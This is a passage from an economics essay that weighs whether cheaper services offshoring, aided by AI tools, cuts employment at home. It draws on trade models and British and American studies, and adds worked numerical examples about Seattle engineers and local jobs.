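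Part of the decline is national. American employment in finance, information and professional services has fallen by 1.9% since November 2022 while output has grown, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy*. Axios suggests that companies first corrected their pandemic overhiring, then found they could manage with fewer people, and are now cutting further because of AI or in anticipation of it. Interest rates rose during the first stage, so it is nearly impossible to separate their effect from that of the correction. Cao (2026) reported in *Bay Area tech layoffs top 10,000 this year* that economists gave a similar mix of reasons for the region's tech layoffs, which passed 10,000 in the first half of 2026.

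The evidence closest to offshoring comes from San Francisco's tax records, which Egan uses to show that technology companies founded before the pandemic have kept reducing the share of their payroll in the city. That share would fall if a company hired in Bangalore, but also if it hired in Austin, or perhaps if its programmers began working from home across the bay. To tell which happened, the city would have to match its tax filings with records of where each company employs the rest of its staff.

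## Whether offshoring services has reduced employment at home

Premise 5, that nothing at home makes up for the loss, is true only if the savings from offshoring create fewer jobs at home than offshoring moves abroad.

### How cheaper offshoring can raise demand for home workers

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, who proposed the rule for when a task moves abroad, also worked out what happens at home when moving tasks gets cheaper. Everyone in their model has a job, so the effects appear in pay instead of employment. For workers whose tasks become easier to send abroad, the change in pay is

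ŵ = −Ω̂ + μ₁p̂ − μ₂ × dI ÷ (1 − I)

Here Ω is the average cost of doing those tasks, relative to doing them all at home. p is the price of products that rely heavily on these workers, relative to other products, and I is the share of the tasks done abroad. A hat marks a percentage change, and μ₁ and μ₂ measure how strongly pay responds.

The −Ω̂ term is the productivity effect. When offshoring gets cheaper, a firm pays less for the same work, much as if its own workers had become more productive. It can then produce more and needs more people for the tasks that stay at home. The middle term is the relative-price effect. If a large country produces more software because engineering has become cheaper, the price of software falls relative to other products, which tends to lower engineers' pay. The last term is the labour-supply effect. Workers whose tasks have moved abroad compete for the remaining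 ones, which also pushes pay down.

In the earlier example, a year of an engineer's time cost $180,000 in Seattle and $60,000 in Bangalore before friction. Suppose a product takes ten engineers' worth of work, and three engineers' worth is already done in Bangalore at a friction of 2, costing $120,000 each. An AI tool then cuts friction by 10%. The work already abroad now costs $108,000 per engineer, which saves $36,000 without moving anyone's job. Another engineer's work, which had a friction of 3.2, would now cost $172,800 in Bangalore, so it moves there too, but this saves only $7,200.

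When offshoring becomes cheaper, firms save mostly on work they had already moved abroad. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg therefore find that moving the first tasks abroad lowers pay at home, at least in an economy that makes a single product, because there are no such savings yet to offset the labour-supply effect. Later reductions in the cost of offshoring can raise pay.

The company's total saving is 2.7% of its engineering bill. To go from six engineers in Seattle back to seven, it would have to grow by about 17%, and a price cut of 2.7% is unlikely to attract enough customers for that. If new jobs make up for the lost one, most of them will probably be at other employers, such as customers who now pay less for software. A study of only the firms that offshore would not count them.

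The model also covers skilled work. If engineering becomes easier to offshore, the relative-price and labour-supply effects that hurt engineers raise the pay of less skilled workers, such as baristas. But the model has no cities, so it doesn't account for how baristas' jobs depend on engineers' local spending.

### Two British studies

The best evidence on services comes from Britain, where the statistics office surveys about 16,000 businesses a year on what services they buy abroad and from which countries. In *The Spillover Effect of Services Offshoring on Local Labour Markets*, Magli (2022) used these records for 2000 to 2015 to test whether groups of firms that imported more services employed more people. Each group consisted of firms in the same sector and commuting area, such as architects in Cardiff.

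To separate cause from effect, Magli used a shift-share instrument, as Moretti did. It predicted each group's imports from the growth in services that the United States, Germany, France and Ireland sold to Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. By this estimate, a 10% increase in services offshoring raised a group's employment by about 1.4% and its average pay by about 0.6%. The results were similar when London was excluded. But many groups imported no services at all, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the exact figures depend partly on how the method handles zeros.

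Some of the gain went to firms that did not offshore. When other firms in the same group offshored 10% more, firms that imported no services grew by about 0.6% and firms that did import services by about 0.3%. Non-offshoring firms may have sold more to the offshoring ones, or hired people who had left them, but Magli could not see which firms traded with each other, so these explanations are informed guesses. Employment at non-offshoring firms rose about twice as much when the imported services were inputs, such as an architect's software, as when they competed with what the importing firm sold.

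Support workers did not share in these gains. Magli matched the trade data with a survey of workers from 2000 to 2012 and found that managers, professionals and technicians gained the most. Full-time employment in sales, hospitality, hairdressing and elementary jobs such as cleaning did not respond.

This finding is little help in judging whether cafés lose customers when engineers leave. Magli's method compares sectors within an area and removes anything that affects the whole area in a given year. If Cardiff's software firms moved work to India and every café in the city lost trade as a result, the estimate would leave out most of that loss.

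*The Labour Market Effects of Services Importing* (De Lyon, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing 166 whole commuting areas in England and Wales between 2003 and 2016. It measures three-year changes and predicts each area's imports using its earlier purchases from each country and how fast that country's sales to other rich countries then grew.

An extra £1,000 of services imports per worker raised an area's employment by 4.7%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 9%. That is much larger than the average rise over three years, which was £180. The same £1,000 increase reduced employment by 13% at firms that imported services, which had about 15% of the jobs, and raised it by 7% at firms that did not. In an area with 100,000 jobs and an average rise in imports, these estimates imply that importing firms lost about 360 jobs while the rest gained about 1,070.

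| | Magli | De Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2015 | 2003–2016 |
| Comparison | sectors within an area | whole areas |
| Increase in services imports | 10% | £1,000 per worker |
| All local employment | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| Employment at importing firms | +0.3% | −13% |
| Employment at other firms | +0.6% | +7% |
| Pay | average +0.6% | 90th percentile −5.7% |

The rows on importing firms conflict less than they seem to, because Magli's 0.3% measures how an importing firm responds when its neighbours import more, while De Lyon's 13% includes the effect of the firms' own imports. The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. OECD's *Services trade and labour market outcomes in the United Kingdom* also reports that more services trade raises average pay, though it covers exports as well as imports.

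In De Lyon's study, pay fell mainly among high earners. For each extra £1,000 of imports per worker, pay fell by 5.7% at the 90th percentile of local earnings and by 3.8% at the 75th, although the second figure is within the margin of error in the study's preferred analysis. Pay in the bottom half did not detectably change. Managers' average pay fell by 9%, and pay also fell in occupations that involve non-routine thinking, which would include most engineering. Offshoring of goods, by contrast, has usually hurt lower-paid workers.

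### What the British results mean for support jobs

The new jobs in De Lyon's areas were mainly in industries outside tradable services and manufacturing. These include cafés, shops and childcare, which makes this the most encouraging result for support workers in the research on offshoring. But they also include hospitals, schools and builders, and growth there would not help a waiter much. De Lyon's 2021 draft mentions the result without giving any figures.

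If cafés and shops did gain, the savings from offshoring must have brought them more business than they lost when jobs moved abroad. This is possible even if premise 4 is right and each engineer supports one or two local jobs, because the importing firms' customers have more to spend where they live.

Lower pay for top earners should do only modest harm to local services, far less than losing those workers would. In the earlier illustration, each engineer's own spending supported two-thirds of a local job. At that rate, a 5.7% pay cut for 1,000 engineers would directly remove about 38 local jobs, compared with about 670 if they all left.

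The British estimates could still be wrong by a wide margin. In a stricter test that compares only countries supplying the same service, De Lyon's employment estimate falls from 4.7% to 4.3%, and the margin of error includes zero. Research on industries is also less favourable. A study of rich countries cited by IZA World of Labor found that 1% more offshoring reduced employment in the same sector by 0.15% in manufacturing and 0.08% in services. Employment may have grown in other sectors, but these results do not show that it did.

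### American workers and India

British imports came mostly from rich countries, so the most relevant American study is one about China and India. Liu and Trefler (2019), in *A sorted tale of globalization*, matched imports of services to the occupations that produce them and compared white-collar workers' jobs and earnings from one year to the next between 1996 and 2007. They estimated the total effect of ten years of rising imports from the two countries:

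- The share of workers who switched to a lower-paying occupation rose from 21% to 28%.
- The share who switched to a higher-paying one rose from 17% to 23%.
- White-collar unemployment may have risen from 3.0% to 3.5%, but this estimate is imprecise.
- Average earnings fell by 1%.

Although the average effect was small, workers who moved down lost 15% of their earnings, and those who became unemployed lost 47%. Exports of services partly offset the effects on switching and unemployment. Liu and Trefler's estimates were different in an earlier draft from 2017, which put the possible rise in unemployment at 0.9 percentage points and the fall in average earnings at 2.3%.

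This is fairly good evidence that competition from educated, low-paid workers abroad did not cause mass white-collar unemployment in its first decade. It is weaker evidence about the effect on the places where white-collar workers lived, because the survey returns to the same addresses and loses track of people who move, such as engineers who give up and leave for another city, even though their departure hurts local cafés most.

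### What multinationals did at home

Kovak, Oldenski and Sly (2021), in *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms*, used tax treaties and data from 1987 to 2007 to separate the effect of offshoring from the effect of business success, which leads companies to hire both at home and abroad. A treaty that stops two governments from taxing the same profit makes a foreign office cheaper to run, and its timing has little to do with how many Americans a particular company wants to hire.

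In a study of tax treaties, Kovak and colleagues found that 10% more employment at foreign affiliates raised employment at the American parent company by 1.3%. The typical multinational in Revelio's data had 275 staff abroad and 725 at home in 2019. For that company, 28 more jobs abroad would bring about nine more at home. If the same ratio held from 2019 to 2024, its growth abroad would explain about 30 of the 121 jobs it added in America. Kovak and colleagues also report that the simple correlation between employment abroad and at home is much larger than the causal estimate, so it overstates how much offshoring raises employment at home.

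The gain in jobs was smaller across whole industries and regions than inside the parent companies. When multinationals that split their production between countries expanded abroad, employment fell at American firms in the same industry that were not multinational. For example, a small software company with no office in India may lose customers to a rival that employs cheaper engineers there. In De Lyon's British data, by contrast, firms that did not import services gained jobs, but they included cafés and builders, which do not compete with the importers.

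Opening a new affiliate also brought much less growth at home than expanding an existing one. This fits Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's argument, since a company just starting to offshore has no existing work abroad to save on. The difference matters for the current wave of offshoring because about 500 of India's capability centres have opened since 2020/21.

### Whether the results apply to capability centres and AI

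Magli's main measure leaves out trade between related companies, such as an American bank's Bangalore office writing software for its parent, because firms report it in a vague category that could cover almost anything. The omission matters less than one might expect, because Magli gets similar results when this trade is included. De Lyon leaves it out only where firms did not assign it to a particular service, and Kovak and colleagues, who studied only affiliates, also found a gain. Liu and Trefler, however, counted only trade between unrelated companies, so the evidence on India comes from suppliers like Infosys and not from capability centres.

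A more serious problem is that most of the imports came from rich countries. By 2016, about three-quarters of the imported services in De Lyon's data came from the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, and less than 4% came from India. A British carmaker that hires German engineers is probably buying expertise it could not easily find at home, while a company that hires in Bangalore is often replacing people it could have hired locally at higher wages. Magli's causal estimates depend especially heavily on rich countries, because they use what America, Germany, France and Ireland were selling to predict imports.

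Spending understates India's role. India sold Britain about £1.6 billion of these services in 2016, and the United States sold £9.1 billion. If a year of work cost £30,000 in India and £120,000 in America, Britain's spending would have bought about 53,000 years of work from India and 76,000 from America. These prices are invented, but at any realistic prices India's share of the work would be much larger than its share of the spending. Liu and Trefler also found small average effects when looking specifically at India and China. Together, these points show that imports from India have not destroyed very many jobs so far, but not that they create jobs.

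AI could also remove the jobs through which the gains reach workers. When programming moved abroad, people at home could still decide what to build, design the system and deal with customers. In the ten-engineer example, six engineers' worth of work stays in Seattle, so 10% growth in output creates 0.6 of a job there. If AI agents take over the work of four of those six, the same growth creates only 0.2. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg also left out cases in which certain tasks have to be done in the same place, such as a nurse's and a surgeon's during an operation. If a product manager has to sit with the engineers, that job will move to Bangalore with them.

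Even if AI agents do the complementary office work, the savings could still create local jobs when people spend them on services that need workers nearby, such as restaurant meals and repairs. De Lyon found job gains mainly outside tradable services, which suggests that complementary office work was not the main source of new jobs. But the savings must reach local households to have this effect, and they may instead go to shareholders in another state or to a foreign AI supplier that charges enough to keep them.

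The historical evidence is least useful for judging what would happen if work moved abroad much faster than before. In the areas De Lyon studied, imports grew by an average of £60 per worker a year, which gave people time to retrain, retire or find another employer. If capable AI agents and cheaper offshoring together removed a large part of a city's engineering work in two years, the losses would come first, and many of the new jobs might take much longer to appear.

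### How a national gain can include local losses

None of these studies directly measures the effect on total national employment. Both British studies compare places or sectors and remove changes that affected the whole country in a given year. If Bristol imports more services and gains jobs relative to Leeds, total employment may have risen, or Bristol may have drawn workers and customers away from Leeds. De Lyon notes that few people in Britain move for work, which makes the second explanation less likely. He acknowledges, however, that the estimates miss nationwide effects such as lower prices.

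Some areas can also lose jobs even when the average area gains them. In De Lyon's results, importing firms shrink by 13% and others grow by 7%, and total employment rises because importing firms have only about 15% of the jobs. If the same percentages applied in a town where importing firms had more than about 35% of the jobs, total employment there would fall. This is an extrapolation, since hardly any of the areas came close to that share, but it describes the risk for a town with one dominant employer.

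The gains from offshoring are also likely to be spread across more places than the losses. Suppose 1,000 engineering jobs leave Seattle and 1,900 local support jobs disappear as a result, while cheaper software allows firms across the country to create 5,000 new jobs. The country gains 2,100 jobs overall. Greater Seattle has a little over 1% of American jobs, so if the new jobs are spread in proportion, it gets about 65 of them and still loses more than 2,800 overall.

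British evidence on outward foreign direct investment (OFDI), or companies' investment abroad, shows something like this pattern. *Exposure to OFDI and regional labour markets* (Gagliardi, Iammarino and Rodríguez-Pose, 2021) compared local areas by how much their initial industries later invested abroad. Job losses were concentrated in the most exposed areas and fell mainly on people doing routine work. Those areas had no significant offsetting increase in non-routine jobs. An earlier version, *Offshoring and the Geography of Jobs in Great Britain*, found that exposed areas lost routine jobs whether companies had moved production to rich countries or poorer ones. The investment covered many kinds of production, not just services, so it is an imperfect guide to engineering. But it includes companies' own operations abroad, which De Lyon's import figures capture only in part, and the results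 show that places that lose jobs to offshoring do not necessarily get the new ones.
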